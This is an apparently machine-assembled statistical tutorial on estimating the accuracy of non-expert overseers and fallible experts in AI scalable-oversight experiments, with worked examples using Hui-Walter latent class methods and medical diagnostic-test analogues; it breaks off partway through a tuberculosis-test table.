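# Estimating expert and overseer accuracy from one or two expert labels per item

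## Why scoring overseers against fallible experts misleads

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In its small-scale experiments, overseers without expert knowledge judge an AI system's answers, often with AI help, and researchers count how often they judge correctly. The answer key for this count usually comes from experts, who also make mistakes. If the researchers treat the key as the truth, the experts' mistakes end up in the overseers' scores.

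### What an oversight experiment measures

Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe its three roles in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A non-expert wants something from the model but cannot oversee it unaided. The model is capable enough for the task but may not do what the person wants. An expert who takes no part in the work evaluates the output. The gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision measures how well the oversight technique works.

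Experts supply the answer key because there is rarely anyone else to do it. The non-expert and the model can't, since their judgements are being tested. A computer can check some programs and formal proofs, but a person has to judge a question of contract law or a claim about strawberries.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers to judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot. Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled every sentence, and their majority view became its "golden label". A crowd worker's rating counted as correct if it matched that label. Without help, the workers matched it 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker matched it 87.7% of the time. The researchers reviewed some of the golden labels by hand and found them very accurate. Still, neither percentage distinguishes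 mistakes by the worker or AI from mistakes in the golden labels, and the more accurate the worker or AI is, the larger the share of mismatches that will come from wrong labels.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions that experts had written or verified. In one study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, after reading an answer from GPT-4 and researching it online. They got 73% or 74% right, depending on whether they also had AI-written research tips, while GPT-4 alone got 75%. One wrong entry in the 48-question answer key would move GPT-4's score by two points, as much as the gap between GPT-4 and the freelancers.

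Other researchers take their answer keys from existing data sets. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) scored people and a model on items from nine such data sets. One was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions that experts have since had to recheck and revise, as *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes.

### The terms

An *item* is one AI answer, and its *true status* is whether the answer is correct. Nobody observes true status directly. Suppose that a *rater* judges each item by either accepting or rejecting it. The two raters here are the expert and the *overseer*, a less expert judge whose accuracy the experiment is meant to measure.

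A rater can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so measuring accuracy takes two numbers. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects. The terms come from medicine, where sensitivity measures how well a test catches disease, but here specificity measures how well a rater catches bad answers, which is what safety researchers mostly care about.

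A *stratum* is a group of items, such as a subject or a difficulty level, and its *prevalence* (π) is the share of its items whose answer is correct. Plain accuracy can overstate a rater's skill because it depends on prevalence. Someone who accepts everything scores 80% in a stratum where 80% of the answers are correct. The *Youden index*, J = Se + Sp − 1, removes that advantage. It is zero for a rater who accepts everything or guesses, and one for a perfect rater.

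*Conditional independence* holds between two raters if, among items of the same true status, one rater's error gives no information about the other's. A competent overseer and a competent expert will still agree often, because both respond to whether the answer is correct, but nothing else may link them, such as a trick question that fools both or a textbook error that both have learned. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary paper, explains that for someone who already knows an animal's true status, the result of one test should not change the expected result of the other. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) has a weaker version, in which the raters may share a source of error if the researchers have recorded it and compare items that are alike in that respect.

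### A worked example

This invented example has 800 AI answers in two strata of 400. 80% of the answers are correct in the easier stratum and 40% in the harder one. The overseer has Se 0.85 and Sp 0.65. The expert is better on both but still fallible, with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.85. Each has the same Se and Sp in both strata (*constant accuracy*), and their errors are conditionally independent.

Under conditional independence the probabilities multiply within each true status. The share of items that both raters accept is therefore

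π × Se(overseer) × Se(expert) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(overseer)) × (1 − Sp(expert)).

The first term covers correct answers that both raters accept, and the second covers wrong answers that both accept. *Interferon-gamma release assay for the diagnosis of latent tuberculosis infection* gives the same expression for a pair of tuberculosis tests, along with expressions for the other three outcomes. The easier stratum has 320 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so both raters accept 320 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 244.8 correct answers and 80 × 0.35 × 0.15 = 4.2 wrong ones, 249 in all. The remaining counts are calculated the same way. These counts are averages, so they contain no sampling noise.

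| Stratum | Both accept | Only overseer accepts | Only expert accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (80% correct) | 249 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 400 |
| Harder (40% correct) | 135 | 85 | 45 | 135 | 400 |
| Pooled | 384 | 136 | 96 | 184 | 800 |

Suppose a researcher has only the pooled counts and scores the overseer as if the expert were perfect. The expert accepted 384 + 96 = 480 answers, and the overseer accepted 384 of those, so the estimated Se is 0.80. The expert rejected 136 + 184 = 320, and the overseer rejected 184 of those, so the estimated Sp is 0.575. The two agree on 568 of the 800 items, so the estimated accuracy is 0.71.

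All three figures are too low. The overseer's true sensitivity is 0.85 and its true specificity is 0.65. Of the 800 answers, 480 are actually correct, so its true accuracy is (480 × 0.85 + 320 × 0.65) / 800 = 0.77. Scoring against the fallible expert lowers the Youden index from 0.50 to 0.375, a loss of one quarter.

### Where the six points go

The expert rejects 48 correct answers and accepts 48 wrong ones, and the whole loss comes from those 96 items. The two kinds of error happen to be equal in number, so the expert accepts 480 answers, exactly as many as are correct, which makes the expert look more reliable than it is.

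Of the 48 correct answers that the expert rejected, the overseer accepts 85%, or 40.8 on average. Of the 48 wrong answers that the expert accepted, the overseer rejects 65%, or 31.2 on average. These 72 correct judgements count as errors. On the other 24 items, the overseer makes the same mistake as the expert and gets credit for it. The net loss is 48 items out of 800, or six percentage points of measured accuracy.

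Expert error therefore lowers a good overseer's score more than a bad one's. Someone who flips a coin still scores their true accuracy of 0.50 against this key, but a flawless overseer scores only 0.88, the expert's own accuracy. Measured improvements are also too small: if AI help raised the overseer's true Se and Sp by ten points each, measured accuracy would rise by only 7.6 points. As long as errors are independent, no overseer can appear more accurate than the expert. Jain and colleagues expect golden labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suggest that researchers may need new ways of making them if AI ratings become as good as the experts'.

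The size of the error also depends on prevalence, which makes results hard to compare across groups. Below are the same overseer's scores for each stratum.

| Items | Apparent Se | Apparent Sp | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier stratum | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.745 | 0.81 |
| Harder stratum | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.675 | 0.73 |
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The overseer's Se and Sp are 0.85 and 0.65 in every row, but a researcher might read these results as showing that it grows more suspicious when the questions get harder, accepting fewer good answers and catching more bad ones. In the easier stratum wrong answers are scarce, so a large part of what the expert rejects (32 answers out of 100) is correct. When the overseer accepts those correct answers, it looks as if it is missing wrong ones.

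This error grows as the AI under test becomes more accurate. With the same two raters and 95% of the answers correct, the overseer's apparent Sp would be about 0.30, even though the overseer actually catches two out of three wrong answers.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the mirror image in a simulation of medical AI. They scored a perfect diagnostic model against imperfect labels in a population where 10% of cases had the disease. With labels of 90% specificity, the perfect model's sensitivity appeared to be about 53%. The arithmetic is short: among 10,000 cases there are 1,000 real positives and 900 false ones, and the model finds 1,000 of the 1,900. (The paper's abstract attaches the same 53% to labels of 95% specificity, where the formula gives 69%.)

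### When the errors are shared

So far the expert's mistakes have only lowered the overseer's score, but that depends on the expert's and overseer's errors being independent given the true label. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured sensitivity and specificity, depending on whether it errs on the same patients as the test under study. In the worked example, an overseer who copied all the expert's judgements would score 100% despite a true accuracy of 88%.

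AI assistance could produce a milder form of copying if the assistant learned from the same kind of labels that make up the answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately mediocre classifier. The classifier had trained on labels from a public repository, which also supplied the answer key. By that key, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant increase.

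The researchers then had a panel of one radiologist and two residents regrade the images. The panel graded 23 of the 50 as too uncertain to call. On the other 27, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original benefit had come from the 23 uncertain images, where the assistant steered students towards the repository's label.

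Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusion differed between two keys made by experts, which seems right. Their results don't establish that the repository's key was false. The panel members agreed poorly before they conferred, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 for a plain yes or no, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the change also came from dropping images rather than relabelling them, since the repository's own labels gave a similarly weak result on the same 27 images.

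### Medicine's version of the problem, and two ways out

Medicine faced this problem first, because many diseases have no perfect test to compare a new one with. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives an example. Of 200 people, 100 are ill. The established test finds 80 of them and a new test finds 95. Neither raises any false alarms. Judged against the established test, the new one seems to have a specificity of 84%, because 19 of the patients it correctly finds were missed by the established test and count as false alarms, so doctors might reject it.

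Something similar happened with an antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Researchers discarded the test after it showed a specificity of 73% against bacterial culture. A later analysis that allowed for errors in culture estimated that the test's specificity was about 95% and that culture detected only about 62% of cases. That analysis assumed, among other things, that culture never gives a false positive. Terminology has also shifted. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that the preferred term in current reporting guidance is "reference standard" rather than "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain.

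A single table of overseer labels against expert labels is not enough to correct for the expert's errors, because many different pairs of overseer and expert accuracies fit the same four counts. Medical statisticians have found two main sources for the missing information.

One option is to use more strata. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that the error rates of two imperfect tests can be estimated by applying both tests to two populations with different prevalences, provided the tests are conditionally independent given the true status and each is equally accurate in both populations.

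The other is outside knowledge of how accurate the expert is. If the expert's sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, and errors are conditionally independent, algebra is enough to correct the overseer's score. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares several such corrections, and *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives another that divides by the reference's Youden index.

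For example, in the easier stratum the expert has Se 0.90 and Sp 0.85, hence a Youden index of 0.75, and accepts 300 of the 400 answers. If every answer were wrong, the expert would still accept 15% of them, or 60. Each correct answer adds 0.75 to that number, so there are (300 − 60) / 0.75 = 320 correct answers, which is the true number. The overseer accepted 300 answers, and the expert accepted 249 of those, so by the same calculation (249 − 45) / 0.75 = 272 of them are correct. The overseer therefore accepted 272 of 320 correct answers and 28 of 80 wrong ones, which gives its true Se of 0.85 and Sp of 0.65.

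The recovery is exact because 0.90 and 0.85 were assumed to be known exactly. A real experimenter would have at best rough estimates of these values, perhaps from an earlier audit of the same experts, and would need to account for that uncertainty in the overseer's score.

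## What each arrangement of labels can identify

Researchers can sometimes estimate the expert's accuracy from the labels instead of assuming it. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited items of the same kind would determine its value uniquely. Three labels per item, from raters with independent errors, identify every rater's error rates. Whether two labels are enough depends on who gave them and how the items are grouped. It therefore makes sense to start with how many expert labels the items in real data sets carry, and whether the experts influenced each other.

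### Expert labels in existing data sets

Often each item has only one expert label. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate between two copies of an AI model helps people judge scientific claims. The team wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements and collected 507 human judgements. Each pair therefore has about five overseer labels but only one expert label, the team's own view of which statement is true. Jain and colleagues used majority labels as their answer key, which hides the disagreements that could be used to estimate the trained raters' error rates.

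GPQA is a set of 448 very hard multiple-choice science questions, each with its writer's answer and the answers of two other experts. An expert can be treated as accepting an AI's answer if it matches their own. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts matched the writer 65% of the time, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they recognised in retrospect. But the standard test set is the 198-question "Diamond" subset, which includes only questions that both experts got right, so its expert labels can't help estimate how often experts err. A question's writer could also revise it after the first expert's feedback, in which case the second expert answered a different version.

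OpenAI's benchmark *FrontierScience* (2026) has the same gap. At least one independent expert reviewed each olympiad-style question and at least two reviewed each research question, but the writer and reviewers then had to agree or drop the question. This probably improves the answer key, but it leaves only unanimous labels.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one to three experts reviewed each question to help its writer improve it, with a five-minute limit on checking. Later audits disagree about how many answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covers an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which combined human review with AI analysis. Phan and colleagues ran two audits of 200 questions and found expert disagreement of 15.4% and 18%. The 18% would have been 25% with a single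 reviewer, so some of a lone auditor's disagreements come from the auditor's own mistakes.

*HLE-Verified* reviewed all 2,500 questions, passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Outside experts screened each question, AI models tried to solve it, and internal experts, who saw both results, made the final decision. Each question therefore has more than one expert opinion, but the internal experts' opinion depends on the earlier results.

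*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to three separate labels. Its 319 medical questions each have an official answer and the answers of two clinicians who did not see it. One clinician answered every question, and the other came from a pool of nine. But both had read the same long GPT-4 answer to each question, and the team had selected these answers so that 80% were wrong. Partway through, the team told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). This clinician had apparently been relying on GPT-4, although the pool showed no significant change. If both clinicians rely on the same wrong answer, they will make the same mistake.

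The other data sets in *FindTheFlaws* were labelled in different ways. For 648 programming problems, two annotators judged each program and a computer scientist reviewed only the 32 disputed cases, so those verdicts cannot be used as a third label on every program. For an extended version of GPQA Diamond, the checkers started from a solution based on the question writer's own explanation. The most useful labels are on 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. Two or three experts reviewed every sentence, working independently except on five surgery questions. The two reviewers disagreed on 16% of the Lojban sentences and 20% of the surgical ones.

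Mathematicians have produced the largest sets of partly double-labelled AI answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts judged 5,062 AI-written proofs, and about 10% of the proofs went to two judges. After several hundred proofs, the judges also got an AI summary of possible problems. The team found that the summaries did not significantly change how often judges agreed with the AI model, but two judges who both relied on the summary could still overlook the same flaw. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded more than 40% of the solutions, but they could consult an AI verdict and discussed their differences afterwards. The grades from before the discussion are the ones to use for estimating error rates.

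### Counts and unknowns

Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how often a judge is wrong from their double-graded proofs, on which two judges agreed 90.4% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if every judge errs independently at the same rate p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p = 5%. One agreement rate is enough to estimate p because p is the only unknown.

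It also assumes that judges are as likely to reject a correct proof as to accept a wrong one. Without that assumption, the answer is no longer unique. The judges accepted about 43% of all proofs. If they accepted the same share of the double-graded ones, the acceptance and disagreement rates fit judges who never reject a correct proof but accept 8% of the wrong ones, with 38% of the proofs correct. The rates fit equally well if judges never accept a wrong proof but reject 11% of the correct ones, with 48% correct. The two rates alone can't distinguish these cases, but the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from overlooked errors, which points towards the first case and a specificity nearer 92% than 95%.

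Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts in *latent class models*, which treat true status as hidden and estimate it together with the raters' error rates. Each rater adds two unknowns, sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), and each stratum adds one, its prevalence. R raters who each accept or reject an item can produce 2^R patterns. The pattern counts in a stratum must add up to its known number of items, so each stratum supplies 2^R − 1 independent counts.

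If accuracy may differ between strata, each new stratum adds its own 2R + 1 unknowns, so extra strata never help and at least three raters are needed. If accuracy is constant, S strata share the same 2R error rates. There are then S × (2^R − 1) counts for 2R + S unknowns, and two raters can be enough when there is a second stratum.

The table assumes conditional independence, constant accuracy and raters who do better than guessing. "Interchangeable" experts have the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), so it matters only whether both accept, both reject or they split.

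| Labels on each item | Strata | Independent counts | Unknowns | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one overseer | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |
| One expert, one overseer | 2 | 6 | 6 | If the prevalences differ |
| One expert, one overseer | 3 | 9 | 7 | If at least two prevalences differ |
| Two interchangeable experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Two interchangeable experts | 2 | 4 | 4 | If the prevalences differ |
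| One overseer, two interchangeable experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Three different raters | 1 | 7 | 7 | Yes |

The usual oversight experiment has one expert and one overseer label items in a single stratum, which isn't enough to identify either rater's accuracy. In the easier stratum of the worked example, the four counts fit a perfect expert as well as the real one, if the overseer has a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.49 and the prevalence is 75%. Each rater accepted 51 answers that the other rejected, so a perfect overseer and a poor expert would fit too. Even with unlimited items of the same kind, we couldn't tell which rater is better.

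Assumptions can replace missing counts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates an AI system's accuracy from one narrow specialist's judgment per multiple-choice question. The specialist is chosen at random and judges only the option in their own field. For example, a cardiologist might rule out heart disease. If there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, its accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 0.90, the accuracy is 0.70.

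The formula assumes that specialists never make mistakes. If 5% of their rejections fell on the correct option, q would drop to 0.87 and the estimate to 0.61. The estimate drops three times as far as q because the formula multiplies q by three.

### Why enough counts may not suffice

A model may not be identified even when there are at least as many independent counts as unknowns. Each count gives an equation, but some of the equations may repeat what the others already imply. Many researchers believe that having enough counts guarantees identification, though Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that the statistician Leo Goodman refuted this in 1974.

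A second stratum adds no information if it has the same prevalence as the first. If 80% of the answers were correct in both strata of the worked example, both would have the same proportions of each label combination. The researcher would have six counts but only three independent ones, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. Splitting the items into ten such strata would not help, because each would repeat the same proportions.

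Identification fails in a different way when the overseer guesses. Two interchangeable experts and one overseer give five counts for five unknowns. But guesses carry no information about true status, so the experts' error rates would have to be estimated from their own labels alone, which give only two counts for three unknowns. The model is therefore identified only if the overseer is competent, which is a problem when the experiment is meant to test the overseer's competence.

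Even a good design leaves two solutions that predict the same counts. The second solution swaps the names "correct" and "wrong", so 80% correct becomes 20% correct, the expert's Se and Sp become 0.15 and 0.10, and the overseer's figures change in the same way. Researchers exclude the second solution by assuming that the raters are better than chance, which is usually safe for experts.

### What a third label adds

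Suppose a second expert, as accurate as the first, also judges the easier stratum. Each of the three raters accepts 75% of the items. If an acceptance scores 0.25 and a rejection scores −0.75, each rater's scores average zero. The average product of two raters' scores is then their covariance, which measures how much they agree beyond chance. Under conditional independence, this covariance equals π(1 − π) times the product of their Youden indices. The covariance is 0.06 between the overseer and either expert, and 0.09 between the two experts.

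Dividing 0.06 by 0.09 cancels the prevalence and the shared expert, so the overseer's Youden index must be two thirds of an expert's. To get the actual values, the researcher needs the prevalence, and for that all three labels have to be on the same items. The average product of the three scores equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) times all three Youden indices, which is −0.027 here. Its square, divided by the three covariances multiplied together, is 2.25, and everything cancels except the prevalence:

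(1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)) = 2.25.

Only π = 0.8 and π = 0.2 satisfy this. If the raters beat guessing, the minus sign in −0.027 means that π is 0.8. The experts' covariance then gives a squared Youden index of 0.09 / 0.16, so their index J is 0.75. The overseer's index is 0.50. An expert's acceptance rate is (1 − Sp) + πJ, so 1 − Sp = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, which gives Sp = 0.85 and Se = 0.90.

Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas of this type for three medical tests to show how the two-way and three-way associations determine the estimates. They warn that the formulas have no basis if conditional independence fails. In the example, if both experts had learned the same mistake from a textbook, their covariance might rise from 0.09 to 0.12. The overseer would then seem to have half the experts' Youden index instead of two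 thirds.

In a real case from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The latent class model estimated that 5.4% of the workers had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Scored against the majority verdict, they would have missed only 15%, 25% and 16%, partly because each radiologist helped to form the majority. The model's miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 workers had the condition.

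Walter and Irwig add that correlated errors between the first and third readers would also fit the results. With seven counts and seven unknowns, no counts are left to test for that correlation. With an expert and an overseer labeling items in three strata, two counts are left over.

### Experts who work in rotating pairs

Many projects have a pool of experts but assign only two to each item, and the pairs vary from item to item. Research on crowdsourcing shows that these varying pairs can sometimes replace a third label on the same item. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) studies workers who each share tasks with only a few others. It assumes that a worker is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, so Se = Sp = p, and it defines the worker's skill as 2p − 1, which then equals the Youden index.

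If two workers' errors are independent, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals, in expectation, the product of their skills, whatever the prevalence. Three experts' accuracies can therefore be estimated without any item having three labels. Suppose experts A and B agree on 86% of their joint items, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's squared skill, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. A therefore has a skill of 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. Dividing A's two products by 0.9 gives skills of 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, or accuracies of 90% and 80%.

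Ma and colleagues worked out when raters' skills can be identified, using a network in which a line joins any two raters who have judged enough of the same items. If the network is connected, the skills can be identified only if some closed loop has an odd number of raters, such as a triangle. Identification also requires an assumption that rules out the mirror-image solution, in which every rater's skill is reversed. One such assumption is that the raters are right more often than wrong on the whole.

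If every item in an oversight experiment is labeled by one expert and one overseer, every line runs between an expert and an overseer, so all loops are even. Multiplying all the experts' skills by a constant and dividing all the overseers' skills by it then leaves every product unchanged, so agreement rates alone cannot determine their accuracies. For example, a 90% accurate expert with overseers at 80% and 70% produces the same agreement rates as a 98% accurate expert with overseers at 75% and 67%. Recruiting more people does not fix this, but giving some items to two experts or two overseers does.

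Pairs of overseers are cheaper. Jain and colleagues collected 5.5 crowd ratings per sentence, more than enough to form triangles. But the crowd's errors were probably not independent. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. If errors were independent, and workers were equally good on accurate and inaccurate sentences, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall is probably because some sentences mislead most people, although a large gap between Se and Sp could also cause it.

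The assumption that Se equals Sp is the weakest part of the method. Consider an overseer who accepts everything in a stratum where 95% of the answers are correct. This overseer catches no wrong answers and has a Youden index of zero. When the overseer is paired with two experts like the one in the worked example, the triangle formula gives an accuracy of 96%, close to the true 95%, but a skill of 0.91 instead of zero.

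If Se and Sp can differ, three raters who rotate in pairs through one stratum again provide too few figures to estimate the unknowns, of which there are seven. Their three tables have three independent counts each, but each rater's acceptance rate appears in two tables, so the nine counts give only six different figures: three acceptance rates and three covariances. The missing figure is the three-way product that gave the prevalence above, and no number of pairs can supply it. Two strata of different prevalence would provide twelve figures for eight unknowns, if accuracy is the same in both.

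Another option is to assume more about the raters. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) proved that pairs of labels can identify every rater's full error rates under certain conditions. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) calls those conditions "restrictive and somewhat unnatural". One condition is that the raters include two separate groups, each with "class specialists" for every class. For accept-or-reject labels, this roughly means that each group has someone who almost never accepts a wrong answer and someone who almost never rejects a correct one. A researcher who knew this would already know much of what the method is meant to estimate.

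The assumption that a rater is equally accurate with every partner also fails in real pools. Dekoninck and colleagues assigned problems by the judges' backgrounds and kept some judges away from undergraduate mathematics, so different pairs saw different kinds of problems. The pairs also shared too few proofs. Thirteen judges form 78 possible pairs, so if the roughly 500 double-graded proofs were spread evenly, each pair would have six or seven, far too few to measure its agreement rate.

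With the same number of double labels, a smaller pool of experts would give better accuracy estimates, provided its members are reliable. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) proved a lower limit on the error of any method that estimates experts' reliability by comparing their labels. This limit depends on the pool's average reliability and on its three most informative members.

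## Estimating both accuracies from two groups of items

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), a paper on medical tests, gives an exact solution for one expert and one overseer judging two groups of items with different prevalence. The solution requires only the counts of who accepted what, and its hardest mathematical step is a square root. By contrast, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects an AI judge's error rates for mistakes in the human labels, but only when the human error rates are already known.

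### What the second stratum adds

In a stratum with prevalence π, a rater's acceptance rate is

m = πJ + (1 − Sp).

As the prevalence rises from zero to one, the acceptance rate rises by J, the rater's Youden index, from 1 − Sp to Se. Under conditional independence, the covariance of the two raters' verdicts is the same expression that appeared above for three raters:

c = π(1 − π) × J(overseer) × J(expert).

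The covariance is the share of items that both raters accept minus the product of their acceptance rates. In the worked example, it is 249/400 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.06 in the easier stratum and 135/400 − 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.09 in the harder one. Each stratum therefore gives three figures, the two acceptance rates and the covariance.

| | Easier stratum | Harder stratum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's acceptance rate | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
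| Expert's acceptance rate | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Covariance | 0.06 | 0.09 | |

The covariance of 0.06 in the easier stratum fits the true prevalence of 80% and Youden indices whose product is 0.375, but it fits a prevalence of 50% and a product of 0.24 equally well.

Each rater has the same Se and Sp in both strata, so any change in a rater's acceptance rate between them comes from the change in prevalence. The change in acceptance rate is proportional to the rater's Youden index, so it is larger for a more skilled rater. The expert's rate falls by 0.30 and the overseer's by 0.20, so the overseer's Youden index is two thirds of the expert's. The single-stratum design needed a third label on every item to estimate this ratio.

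The differences alone don't determine either rater's accuracy. A drop of 0.30 could come from a perfect expert if the prevalence fell by 30 points, or from an expert with a Youden index of 0.5 if it fell by 60 points. We can use the covariances to distinguish these cases. In a stratum with only wrong answers, or only correct ones, true status would not vary, so the two verdicts would have zero covariance. We can therefore extend the trend between the two strata in both directions until the covariance reaches zero, and read off the acceptance rates at those points.

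Let t be the position along this trend, with t = 0 at the harder stratum and t = 1 at the easier one. The overseer accepts 0.55 + 0.20t of the items, the expert accepts 0.45 + 0.30t, and both accept 0.3375 + 0.285t. Subtracting the product of the first two expressions from the third gives the covariance:

0.09 + 0.03t − 0.06t².

This is zero at t = −1 and t = 1.5. At t = −1, the overseer would accept 35% of the items and the expert 15%. These are their acceptance rates for wrong answers, so their specificities are 0.65 and 0.85. At t = 1.5, they would accept 85% and 90%, which are their sensitivities. The two points are 2.5 units apart. The harder stratum is one unit from t = −1, where every answer is wrong, so its prevalence is 1/2.5 = 40%. The easier stratum is two units from t = −1, so its prevalence is 80%. All six estimates match the true values.

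### The general solution

The same reasoning gives formulas for any pair of strata. Call the stratum where the expert accepts more items stratum 1, and let Δ be a rater's acceptance rate in stratum 1 minus that rater's rate in stratum 2. Subtracting one acceptance formula from the other removes the specificity and leaves

Δ = (π₁ − π₂)J

for each rater. The product of the two Youden indices is therefore Δ(overseer) × Δ(expert) / (π₁ − π₂)². Substituting this into the covariances gives two quantities that depend only on the prevalences:

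a = c₁ / (Δ(overseer) × Δ(expert)) = π₁(1 − π₁) / (π₁ − π₂)²

b = c₂ / (Δ(overseer) × Δ(expert)) = π₂(1 − π₂) / (π₁ − π₂)².

That leaves two equations with two unknowns. If k = 1 − a + b, a little algebra shows that k = (2π₁ − 1) / (π₁ − π₂). Adding 4a to k² then makes π₁ cancel from the numerator, since 4π₁(1 − π₁) + (2π₁ − 1)² is always 1. What remains is 1 / (π₁ − π₂)², so

r = √(4a + k²) = 1 / (π₁ − π₂).

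The prevalences follow:

π₁ = (1 + k/r) / 2 and π₂ = π₁ − 1/r.

For each rater, with m₁ as the acceptance rate in stratum 1,

Se = m₁ + Δ(r − k)/2 and 1 − Sp = m₁ − Δ(r + k)/2.

These formulas are equivalent to Hui and Walter's. In the worked example, a = 0.06/0.06 = 1 and b = 0.09/0.06 = 1.5, so k = 1.5 and r = √6.25 = 2.5. The prevalences are (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The overseer's Se is 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.85, and its 1 − Sp is 0.75 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.35. The expert's Se is 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.90, and its 1 − Sp is 0.75 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.15. The overseer's estimated Youden index is therefore 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50, which is the true value, whereas scoring the overseer against the expert gave 0.375.

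The calculation is the same for both raters and does not depend on the expert being more accurate, so it would also show if the expert were less accurate than the overseer.

The formulas fail if either rater's acceptance rate is the same in both strata, because a and b then involve division by zero. This happens for both raters when the prevalences are equal, and for the overseer alone when the overseer guesses. If the expert's acceptance rate differs between strata and the overseer's does not, the overseer's Youden index must be zero. That answers the experiment's main question and leaves only the expert's accuracy unknown.

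### Two tuberculosis tests

Hui and Walter's example compared the tine test, then new, with the standard Mantoux test for tuberculosis. Both are skin tests on the arm, and the result is positive if a large enough hardened area appears within 48 hours. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium. In this report's terms, the tests are the raters, a positive result is an acceptance, and an infected person is a correct answer.

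| Group | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only tine positive | Both negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

With the sanatorium as stratum 1, the formulas give a = 0.43, b = 0.05, k = 0.63 and r = 1.45. The estimated prevalences therefore differ by 1/r, or 69 percentage points.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
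|---|---|---|
| Mantoux, false positives | 0.67% | 0.38 |
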